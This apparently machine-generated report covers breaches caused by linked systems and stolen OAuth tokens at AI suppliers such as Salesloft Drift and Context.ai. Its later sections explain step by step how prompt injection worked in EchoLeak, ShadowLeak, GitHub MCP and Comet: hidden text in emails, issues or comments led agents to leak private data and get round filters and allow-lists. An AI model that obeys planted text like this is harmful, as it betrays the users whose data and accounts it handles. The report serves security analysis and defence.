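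Old and incompatible software made this problem worse. Many of the library's older applications could not pass data to one another, so staff copied it between them by hand, which left multiple copies of staff and customer data on the network. The payroll program at the heating-controls company might have the same weakness. No other program can open its records, but if the clerk exports them to a spreadsheet every month, an intruder can read them there.

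Parliament created the library in 1972 by combining different institutions, and later additions brought more systems. The resulting network was complicated but not well divided, and the library concluded that the intruders got wider access than a modern design would have allowed. Many of the old applications could not be restored after the attack, because suppliers no longer supported them or they would not run on secure modern servers. The library had safe copies of its digital collections, but for months it had nowhere to restore them.

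Several deliberate barriers did work. Defensive software stopped the encryption attack on laptops and desktop computers, though older defensive software on the servers did not. Strong encryption appears to have protected the library's unedited copy of the Electoral Roll, the national list of voters. The attackers found no customers' card details because the library banned storing them on its network and regularly scanned for violations.

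### Jaguar Land Rover: an off switch

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) did the most economic damage in Britain, but the company has said little about how it happened. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2 September 2025) said that the company had limited the impact by "proactively shutting down our systems", and that production and sales were severely disrupted. Outlook Business' *No Strategic Reset* reports that hackers broke in around 31 August and that JLR switched off its entire global IT network.

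JLR paused production for five weeks, restarted on 8 October and returned to normal in mid-November, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). The company brought its systems back in stages. By 25 September it had increased its capacity to process invoices, and its global parts centre was returning to full operation, as it announced in a second *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025).

The public record does not show where the intruders got in or what route they took, according to a review of the evidence by BTW Media, a little-known site. Reporters have linked the attack to a loose group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, but that does not explain how anyone got in or show whether the intruders ever reached the machines that control the production lines.

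Mark Tibbs, a lawyer who works on cyber investigations, gave TechInformed two possible explanations for the stoppage, though he was speculating from outside the company. JLR may have switched off the factory systems as a precaution, or its office systems may have been so closely tied to production that the factories could not run without them. In the first case, JLR might have had working barriers around its plants but not trusted them enough to keep building cars. In the second, separate factory networks would not have been enough, because a factory that cannot receive orders or account for parts has to stop even if its robots still work.

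It is also unclear how far the stoppage extended. Outlook Business lists India among the countries where factories stopped, but Das reported in *JLR India operations remain unaffected by UK plant shutdown, cyber-attack* that the Indian business was unaffected and had enough cars and spare parts in stock. Both reports could be partly true, since a company can keep selling from stock after a factory closes. But reports that the Indian business kept operating do not establish that JLR could isolate it.

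JLR's deliberate shutdown of its systems was therefore the only barrier known to have worked. It may have prevented much worse damage, but it was very expensive. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, estimated a loss to the UK economy of £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* added that the estimate could rise if the attack had significantly affected factory control systems. JLR's profit before tax and exceptional items fell to £14 million for the year, though JLR (2026) also blamed US tariffs and weak sales in China for its lower volumes.

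Most of those 5,000 organisations suffered losses without an intruder entering their own systems. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) reported that the attack targeted JLR alone, but losses spread through its suppliers and dealers. Maersk's partner MSC had a milder version of this problem in 2017. MSC (2017) told customers that its computers were working normally, but it had to find other ways to exchange cargo lists and customs information with Maersk. Separation can keep an intruder out of a company's systems, but the company can still be disrupted if it depends on the victim's systems.

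### The case against fragmentation

These breaches give a security manager good reasons to want fewer systems. Nobody can patch or monitor a machine that is missing from the records. At Equifax, the warning went to the wrong people and the scan missed the vulnerable server. The House Oversight Committee linked the company's difficulties to rapid growth, which had left it with a complex set of old, custom-built systems. The British Library had bought modern monitoring tools, but the old layout of its network kept them from covering everything.

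Old systems also fall behind on security because replacing them is expensive. In 2013, the library took on a legal duty to collect digital publications and paid for the necessary systems from its core budget, so it kept some older applications longer than it intended. In 2022, it lost a government-backed security certificate because those older systems did not meet a revised standard.

Organizations with many systems divide responsibility for them among many people. Before the breach, Equifax's security chief reported to the chief legal officer, while the head of IT reported to the chief executive. The committee found that a management gap prevented the company from carrying out security measures fully and on time. The British Library reported individual risks to senior managers when they were serious enough, but it was less good at assessing small risks together. Its staff noticed in 2022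 that outside contractors' access was becoming hard to manage and planned a review for 2024, but the attack happened before the review.

Poor oversight then delays detection. Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. So many expired certificates suggest that nobody was in charge of renewing them.

All of these failures come from divided management, in which different people, with different records and priorities, look after different systems. This differs from divided access, in which an account or machine in one part of the organisation cannot be used to get into another. Equifax and the British Library had a good deal of divided management but too little divided access, so they had the problems of fragmentation without much containment.

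An organisation can combine its software systems and still restrict access within them. Under its rebuilding plan, the library will replace several customer databases with a single data system and centralise its back-office tools, which should make them easier to maintain. It will also segment the network and apply least privilege. However, an intruder could steal more from a single customer database if the new boundaries fail.

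Accidental silos rarely allow such a clear choice, because systems left unconnected through neglect are often unpatched too. The workshop server at the heating-controls company is hard to reach from the sales manager's mailbox. But if malware arrives on an engineer's laptop, it may reach an unmonitored machine that nobody has updated for years. Connecting the server to the office network would let the IT staff maintain it, but would also give intruders a new route to it.

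Central management can destroy divided access. The administrator who logged in to Maersk's MeDoc server was making an inventory, which a company with unknown machines needs. But the account had permanent rights across the network, and logging in left its credentials where NotPetya could steal them. Banks's rule of temporary rights would have allowed the inventory without giving the account such broad rights permanently.

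### How far four cases go

No one has compared two otherwise similar organisations, one with separate systems and one with connected systems, under the same attack. The nearest substitute is to compare what survived with what did not within each organisation.

| What escaped | Likely reason | Planned as protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk's directory copy in Lagos | A power cut | No |
| Maersk's Linux machines and mainframes | NotPetya attacked Windows | Probably not |
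| Seven Maersk businesses | Unknown | Unknown |
| Equifax's core credit databases | Unknown | Unknown |
| The library's cloud finance and payroll systems | Separate hosting, multi-factor authentication, or both | Multi-factor authentication was |
| The library's laptops and desktops | Defensive software | Yes |
| The library's copy of the Electoral Roll | Encryption | Yes |

The library's cloud systems are the only plausible, documented example of a silo containing damage, and even there a planned defence may have contained it instead. This is weak evidence that accidental separation has protected organisations. But published reviews are unlikely to record such protection, because organisations rarely investigate when a disaster is avoided.

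Suppose intruders break into 100 organisations with divided networks and 100 with open ones. They spread widely in 15 of the divided organisations and 60 of the open ones. If only widespread breaches lead to public reviews, there will be 75 reviews, all describing barriers that failed or were missing. In this invented example, separation prevented 45 widespread breaches, but no public review would record them.

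After the 2017 NotPetya attack, Maersk installed software that disconnects any device behaving suspiciously. Related malware later infected an employee's computer in Russia but spread no further. The public knows about this because Banks mentioned it in a talk about the 2017 attack. He acknowledged that the two attacks were not identical, so the episode doesn't prove that the new software would have stopped NotPetya. Maersk also had reason to publicise the success of a defence it had planned, whereas a company may never find out that an intruder gave up because an old payroll computer had no network connection.

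Many large breaches are also not publicly documented. Powell said that NotPetya hit two American companies harder than Maersk, and that neither had said so publicly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, he also described bigger companies that suffered more and disclosed less. Estimates of the number of victims differ widely, with Powell putting it at about 600 companies and Banks at 7,000. Some insurers have told ransomware victims not to speak publicly, according to Databarracks' *Lessons from the British Library cyber incident review*. Databarracks sells recovery services, but its claim is consistent with how few organisations publish reviews like the library's. Those that do may differ from the rest, perhaps because they are public bodies or, like Maersk, could not have hidden the damage.

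Hindsight also affects the published accounts. Banks's figure of 400 to 500 machines is a guess by someone who had come to favour temporary administrator rights. The British Library blamed its old network while it was replacing it. Both may well be right, but neither tested whether a different setup would have changed the outcome.

The four cases therefore cannot establish how often silos stop intruders, or how much damage agents will add by connecting them. They do show that an organisation can have many systems but few barriers between them. At Equifax, one readable store of passwords gave access to 48 of its databases. The cases also show that time helps only if somebody notices the intruder and acts. Maersk had seven minutes, while the British Library had more than two days after its first alert and Equifax had 76 days.

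The cases also show where a new connection would do the most harm. The library's payroll system kept running while Rhysida destroyed servers on the library's own network. If an agent on one of those servers had held an access token for payroll, the attackers could have used it to get into the payroll system.

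## Connected accounts and stolen access tokens

An intruder with a company's access token may not have to break into the company. Outside services hold many of these tokens, and thieves can steal them there. In 2025 and 2026, thieves took tokens from the suppliers of two AI products and used them to enter other organisations' systems.

### From a click to a stored key

Suppose the sales manager at the heating-controls company signs up for an online assistant that drafts contract renewals from her email. The connection will probably use OAuth 2.0, a standard that Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out. It lets an outside application get limited access to an account once the owner approves. With a Google work account, the process goes roughly like this:

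1. The assistant's website sends her browser to Google. She is usually logged in there already, so she doesn't type a password, and the assistant never learns it.
2. Google shows a consent screen listing the permissions that the assistant wants, known as scopes. One scope might cover reading her calendar, and another might cover reading and sending all her email.
3. She clicks "allow". Google issues the assistant an access token, which soon expires, and a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens.
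4. The assistant's supplier stores the refresh token on its own servers, along with those of its other users.
5. Whenever the access token expires, the assistant uses the refresh token to get another. The manager sees nothing and may be asleep.

Logging out does not end this access, because a Google refresh token keeps working after the browser session that created it ends, as *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains. The token can last until the user revokes it or it goes unused for six months. Changing the password may not stop it either. A copy of Google's documentation on the note-sharing site HackMD lists a password change as a reason for a refresh token to stop working only if the token's permissions include Gmail. If the assistant had asked for the manager's files and calendar instead, she could change her password after a phishing attack without ending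 the assistant's access.

The company's IT staff may never hear about the assistant. By default, employees can give any outside application access to their Google work data, according to Harshawat's *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*. Administrators can change this by classing an application as trusted, limited, restricted to specific data, or blocked.

The company's security now depends partly on the assistant's. In an attack graph, the manager's click adds an arrow from the supplier's servers to her account, and similar arrows run from those servers to the supplier's other customers. If the supplier serves 500 companies, one break-in could expose all of them. The heating-controls company can't patch the supplier's servers or watch them for intruders. Its own login checks do little against a stolen token, because the manager passed them before she clicked "allow".

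### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, hundreds of customers

Salesloft Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support requests. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, thieves used Drift's access tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data-storage service.

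The thieves had been inside Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, as early as March. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, which says Salesloft had not explained how they got into the account or the cloud systems. A Google analyst said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

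His remark appeared in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, which is also the source of the best-known figure for the attack. Austin Larsen of Google said his team knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". The advisory gives no total. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", which could still mean hundreds for a company of its size. Nearly 40 companies had publicly come forward by the time of the later article, so the number that lost data lies between about 40 and the total number of Drift's connected customers.

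Cloudflare (2025), which protects and delivers websites, published the fullest account from a victim. An intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how the support records were organised. On 17 August, the intruder exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not know its own data was affected until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August.

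The intruder did not get into Cloudflare's own services or infrastructure, so in that sense the support records were still a silo. But customers had pasted keys into their requests for help, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. A token for one system can therefore expose others that it was never meant to open, if the first system contains keys to them. When the first reports appeared, Google's incident-response staff had not seen the thieves use any of the stolen keys, so this second stage of the attack may have had little effect.

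Some customers lost much less data because they had given Drift less access. On 9 August, the thieves also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google mailboxes. They could open only the mailboxes at each company that someone had connected to Drift. Elastic, a search-software company, found that the attack had exposed one of its email accounts but not its Salesforce records.

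### Okta and Zscaler

The Drift thefts come close to a case of two similar organisations facing the same attack with different defences, which the older breaches did not include. Okta and Zscaler are both security companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce, and the same group tried to use both companies' tokens.

Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. The thieves had a valid token but used it from an unapproved address, so Salesforce refused it, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Zscaler had no such limit, and the thieves took its customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it.

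Okta had an interest in publicising this success, but Zscaler's security chief drew the same lesson from his own company's failure, which makes Okta's account easier to believe. The comparison concerns a designed boundary, so it doesn't show how well accidental silos work. Address lists also take a lot of work to set up, many cloud services do not support them, and they would probably fail against an intruder who sent requests from the supplier's own servers.

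### Vercel: one employee, "Allow All"

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. On 19 April 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems through Context.ai, a small AI company that was not one of its official suppliers.

In June 2025, Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite" with agents that could write documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have allowed. Context.ai has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, but it also says that the intruder probably stole the access token from Context.ai itself.

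According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google account and used it to take over their Vercel account. From there the intruder moved into an internal environment and began listing and decrypting customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. They often include database passwords or keys to payment services. Vercel has not explained how the intruder got from the Google account to the Vercel one, but either a password-reset message, like the one in the heating-controls example, or a "log in with Google" button would have been enough.

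The intruder could read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Nobody could read a variable back once it was marked, and Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had obtained any of these. But customers had to mark each variable themselves. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the day after disclosing the intrusion, Vercel announced that new variables would be sensitive by default.

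Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) describes the unprotected variables as unencrypted in storage. That is probably wrong, since Vercel's chief executive said the company encrypts them all and, according to the bulletin, the intruder decrypted them. The risk depended on whether Vercel's systems would decrypt a stored value for someone with the right access.

### When the intruder got in

Published start dates for the Vercel breach differ widely. Trend Micro first traced the breach to June 2024, which would have given the intruder 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the start date to February 2026, which shortened the period to about two months. That period begins with malware on a Context.ai employee's computer, so it is not the time the intruder spent inside Vercel.

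| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | Malware steals a Context.ai employee's logins | Hudson Rock found the infection, but inferred that it led to the breach |
| March | An intruder enters Context.ai's servers and probably takes users' tokens | Context.ai |
| March or April | The intruder enters Vercel | Vercel gives no date |
| 10 April | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key | One customer's public post |
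| 19 April | Vercel discloses the breach | Vercel |

The February link comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock, which sells warnings about stolen logins, had only one Context.ai employee with an infected computer in its records. It concluded that the attackers very likely got in through this person, who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Trend Micro marks the March use of the token at Vercel as confirmed, but neither company's statement gives a month for it. The customer who received OpenAI's warning said the key had existed only in Vercel. If so, secrets were already circulating nine days before the disclosure.

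Context.ai noticed an intruder in March, hired investigators and told one customer. It did not realize until April, after Vercel supplied information, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. A supplier can therefore find and respond to a break-in while its users remain unaware that someone else has their tokens.

### Many customers or a deep route

| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
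|---|---|---|
| Exposed through the supplier | More than 700 organisations, potentially | Hundreds of users across many organisations, potentially |
| What the token opened | Salesforce records, or one connected mailbox | An employee's Google account, with "Allow All" |
| How long the stolen tokens worked | Until 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft | Not published |
| Barrier that held | Approved addresses at Okta; mailbox-by-mailbox grants | Variables that nobody could read back |

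Drift exposed far more named organisations than Context.ai did, but in most of them the thieves seem to have stayed inside Salesforce. At Vercel, the access one person had granted to Context.ai let a thief move through two accounts into internal systems, and then reach secrets belonging to customers who may never have heard of the company. A supplier's number of customers determines how many organisations a thief can enter, but how far the thief gets in each depends more on the permissions granted and what the connected account can open.

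Token lifetime mattered little at Cloudflare, where the thieves needed about three minutes to copy the support cases. Even an access token that expired after an hour would have given them enough time. Long-lived tokens did harm at Zscaler, because the thieves could still steal a connection that no longer served any purpose.

All the barriers in the table were designed boundaries. No victim reported that an incompatible format or an unfamiliar system stopped the thieves. This is unsurprising, because connectors are built to overcome both obstacles.

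### A growing number of key-holders

Thieves have repeated the method with other suppliers. From late October 2025 they stole tokens from Gainsight, another business application that connects to Salesforce, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. In June 2026 an intruder planted code in the integration service of Klue, an AI product for studying competitors, and collected customers' access and refresh tokens, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). Klue has 500 customers, according to Salesforce Ben, a trade news site.

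Klue connected to at least nine kinds of service, including Slack, Google Drive and Zoom. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that more than a dozen organisations had confirmed they were affected. At least five were security companies, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026). Being careful gave customers little extra protection once they had handed over a token. Zscaler's security chief said that Drift had passed his company's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

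AI coding tools also hold keys. In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that a breach at OpenCode, one such tool, might expose its users' keys to all three companies' models.

### What the AI had to do with it

AI played very little part in these attacks, although Drift and Context.ai both sold AI products. The thieves used the tokens directly. They did not have to trick a model, and no agent made a bad decision. A scheduling program with the same permissions and stored tokens would have been just as useful to them. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, a security company, told The Hacker News that none of it "required a novel AI attack technique".

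Vercel's chief executive suspected that the intruders had used AI to move faster, because of their speed and how well they knew the company's systems, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. Vercel has published no evidence that would confirm this or rule it out.

These breaches are therefore evidence of the danger of connecting systems in general. Agents increase that danger mainly because they need more connections. A chat window on a website can work with access to sales records alone, but the sales manager's renewal agent needs access to all four of her company's systems. Context.ai's agents also reached users' applications through another outside company, which adds one more place where a token might be exposed.

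Gathering these connections in one agent can make token theft less likely but more damaging. Suppose each supplier, including the agent service, has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its tokens, independently of the others. A company that connects ten systems through ten suppliers has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one token in a year, but if it does, it will usually lose only one. If it connects all ten through one agent service instead, the chance falls to 2 percent, but the thief gets all ten tokens. The expected loss is the same, 0.2 tokens a year.

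Ten tokens stolen together are more useful to a thief than ten stolen separately, because the thief can use what is in one system to get further into another. Companies also rarely disconnect their old tools when they adopt an agent. If this company keeps its ten existing connections and gives the agent ten more, the expected loss doubles to 0.4 tokens a year, not counting attempts to mislead the agent through the material it reads.

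## How text in one system can cause actions in another

Attackers broke into Salesloft and Context.ai to steal their customers' tokens. Prompt injection can give an attacker access without stealing tokens, because the agent already holds them. Customers, job applicants and strangers can all write to systems that a company's agent reads.

### One run of the renewal agent

The sales manager at the heating-controls company asks her agent to prepare a renewal for one customer. The run goes roughly like this:

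1. The agent's software assembles the model's working context, which is all the text that the model processes before it produces its next output. The context starts with the supplier's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the manager's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and says what to do with it. This one asks for recent emails that mention the customer. The software runs the search with the manager's access token.
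3. The mail service returns four emails, and the software adds their text to the working context, below the manager's request. One email comes from a stranger. It mentions the customer, and it also asks for the company's price list to go to an outside address.
4. The model produces its next tool calls from everything in the context. If it treats the stranger's sentence as part of the job, it calls for the price list from the sales database and then for an email with the list attached.
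5. The software makes both calls with the manager's tokens. The price list leaves the company.
6. The agent drafts the renewal, and the manager sees a finished letter.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar attack. A user wants an agent to summarize an inbox, but hidden text in an email leads the agent to forward a month of internal messages.

The origin of the text gets lost between steps 3 and 4. The mail service records who sent each email, and the agent's software records which tool returned which text. But the model receives one long sequence of words and word fragments, and its tool call doesn't show which passage led to it. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight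 to give it.

Developers can label outside text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, suggests wrapping this text in markers and instructing the model never to follow commands between them. This may help, but the markers and the instruction are themselves text in the context, so the model can still ignore them.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for commands. The manager may also well want her agent to act on what an email says. If the customer asks for the renewal to cover 40 units instead of 30, the agent should change the number.

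Ordinary access checks don't help, because the stranger never asks for access.

| Check | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service, step 2 | The manager may read her mailbox | Pass |
| Sales database, step 5 | The manager may read the price list | Pass |
| Mail service, step 5 | The manager may write to an outside address | Pass |

All three results are correct, but no check covers whether the manager wanted the price list sent to this address. People can fall for the same request, as the payroll clerk might. But before the company had an agent, the stranger's email could have no effect until a person read it and decided to act.

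### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Programmers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler kept statistics about its use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

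Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the bills with the notes.

According to Hardy, the compiler was a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the customer and its own licence, and could not keep the two separate. He rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers sometimes had good reasons to write elsewhere. Refusing only the billing file's name would not be enough, because the directory containing that file held other sensitive files and might later hold more.

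The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. An agent can become unsafe in the same way. If it only reads customers' emails and drafts replies for the manager to check, an instruction planted in an email can do little. If the IT staff then connect the agent to the sales database and let it send email, the same instruction can cause a leak, even though nobody has changed the agent's code.

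Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. To have notes written to the billing file, the customer would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the customer did not have.

The remedy is hard to apply to agents. At Tymshare, the customer's file name was in a known place in the command, so the system could tie it to the customer's rights. A stranger's instruction can appear anywhere in an email, and once the model has processed it, no one can tell which rights should apply to the resulting tool call. Applying Hardy's rule would require software outside the model to track where each piece of text came from.

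### Three harmless connectors

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of which agents an attacker can use to steal data. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to find the data and send it out.

Suppose the heating-controls company has three connectors. One reads messages from the support form on its website, which anyone can fill in, another reads the sales database, and the third posts updates to a public page about known faults. Each connector looks harmless on its own, and so does any pair of them.

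| Connectors | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|
| Support form and sales database | Influence the agent, but receive no data |
| Sales database and public page | Nothing, with no way to get text to the agent |
| Support form and public page | Make the agent publish nonsense, but no private data |
| All three | Have customer records published |

Every reviewer may therefore miss the danger. The person who approves the public page sees a tool for posting fault notices, and whoever approved the database connector six months earlier saw a tool that could only read. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A supplier can fix leaks in its own product, but it can't foresee what else a customer will connect.

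A single connector can also supply all three ingredients. An email account contains private data, receives messages from strangers, and lets the agent send messages out. An agent that can only read web pages can still leak data, because it can put stolen data in the address of a page it requests, and whoever runs that site can read the address in its logs.

The trifecta identifies agents that can be used to steal data, but an agent that lacks one of its three parts can still do damage. If an agent reads the support form and can change payroll records, text in the form could make it redirect somebody's salary, even if the agent has no way to send data out.

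### Counting the routes

If an agent can read r systems and write to w systems, there are up to r × w routes by which text in one system can cause a change in the same system or another. An agent that can read and write to eight systems has up to 64 routes. Eight of these lead from a system back to itself, and the other 56 connect different systems. Each direction counts separately because using an email to make the agent change a sales record is a different attack from using a sales record to make it send an email.

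Before the heating-controls company added its agent, an intruder could use one such route, from the mailbox to the sales database through the reset message. Once an agent can read and write to all four of the company's systems, there are up to 12 routes. For the next table, we assume that planted text has a 1 percent chance of working along each route, independently of the others. We chose 1 percent to keep the arithmetic simple.

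| Systems read and written | Routes between different systems | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 12 | 11% |
| 8 | 56 | 43% |
| 16 | 240 | 91% |

The 43 percent is 1 − 0.99⁵⁶. If the agent still reads all eight systems but can write to only one of them, the number of routes drops from 56 to seven and the chance falls to 7 percent. The count should include outlets that seem read-only, such as web access.

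The count leaves out text that the agent writes. If planted text leads the manager's agent to copy an instruction into a customer's record, a colleague's agent may read it the following week and act with the colleague's rights. The attack can then spread from user to user like the identity snowball, but without stolen logins.

Independence is a poor assumption, though, because all 56 routes pass through the same model. The model reads text from the mailbox and the sales database in the same kind of context, so wording that works in an email will often work in a sales record too. The next table keeps the average success rate at 1 percent per route and changes only how the successes cluster.

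| How successes cluster | Chance that at least one route works | Average number of working routes when any does |
|---|---|---|
| Every route is independent | 43% | 1.3 |
| The attacker has a 10% chance of finding text that works on each route with 10% probability | 10% | 5.6 |
| The attacker has a 1% chance of finding text that works on every route | 1% | 56 |

The average number of routes that work is 0.56 in all three rows. A shared model makes it less likely that an attacker finds any route that works, but more likely that an attacker who finds one can use many. Attackers can also improve their chance of finding good wording, because anyone can pay for access to a popular commercial model and test wordings in private before emailing the target.

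Wording that works on an AI agent at one company can also work at other companies that use the same model. Geer and his co-authors described the same kind of monoculture problem in Windows.

### EchoLeak: an email and an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak internal data by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. As Reddy and Gujral explain it, the data moved as follows:

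1. The email waited in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant.
2. Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material, and put both in the model's context.
3. Following the email's hidden instructions, Copilot included an image link in its answer and wrote the internal data into the image's web address.
4. The employee's program loaded the image automatically in order to display the answer, and the request carried the data out.

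The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so someone who listed its tools could easily have concluded that it could not send data out.

Microsoft had built several barriers against such attacks, and the researchers got round each one. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but this email read like a normal business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one format. The program would load images only from addresses on an approved list. A similar list had protected Okta from the Drift thieves, but this one included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web pages on request, and the service passed the data to an address that was not on the list.

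Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June. The company rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

Reddy and Gujral seem to go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from an AI product in real use. The only known thefts through EchoLeak were in researchers' own tests, and Willison lists similar findings against commercial products from April 2023 onwards, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack.

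A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent look up sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and again there was no public evidence of victims.

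### From a bug report to private code

GitHub users can keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) showed how such an issue could expose the owner's private repositories through GitHub's official MCP connector.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository containing a copy of the game Pacman and several private repositories. They planted an issue in the public repository, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at its open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The published details included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

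A single connector to one service supplied all three parts of the trifecta. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* pointed out that the attack did not exploit a bug in the connector. The agent could read the private repositories because it worked through the user's account. *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance on the connector written for Defra, the British environment department, describes the risk as a confused deputy problem and requires tokens limited to specific repositories.

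By default, the program that ran the agent asked the user to approve each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company sells security software for agents, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but it published the agent's full record with the demonstration.

GitHub has since reduced the risk. In August 2025, it began scanning the connector's traffic with public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys (GitHub, 2025). These scans would not have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad. In December, GitHub turned on a filter for suspicious content by default and added an optional lockdown mode, which hides issues and comments in public repositories written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code (GitHub, 2025).

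Lockdown mode addresses the cause more directly by keeping strangers' text away from the agent. But it also blocks bug reports written by ordinary users, and reading those may be why someone wanted the agent. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the demonstration but would also prevent any legitimate task that involves two repositories.

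When Maple discussed the case in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub*, he knew of no active attack of this kind and no complete fix that was easy to apply.

### Between one website and another

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that normally stops one website from reading or changing what another website displays. If a user has a malicious page open in one tab and a bank in another, the malicious page can't read the account balance. Browser makers designed this boundary and have maintained it for decades, so agents can undermine deliberate protections as well as accidental ones.

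An agent can read both tabs if it operates the browser as a person would. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) described an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. The user opened a Reddit discussion and asked the agent to summarize it. A hidden comment in the discussion led the agent to look up the user's email address on Perplexity's site and request a one-time login code. The agent then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the code and the email address in a Reddit reply. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the user's Perplexity account.

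The intruder at the heating-controls company used a reset message in much the same way, but had to control the mailbox first, whereas the Reddit commenter controlled only the comment.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity responded two days later with an incomplete fix. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, but the researchers found that similar attacks still worked after they published their account a week later. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to the aggregator Particle News.

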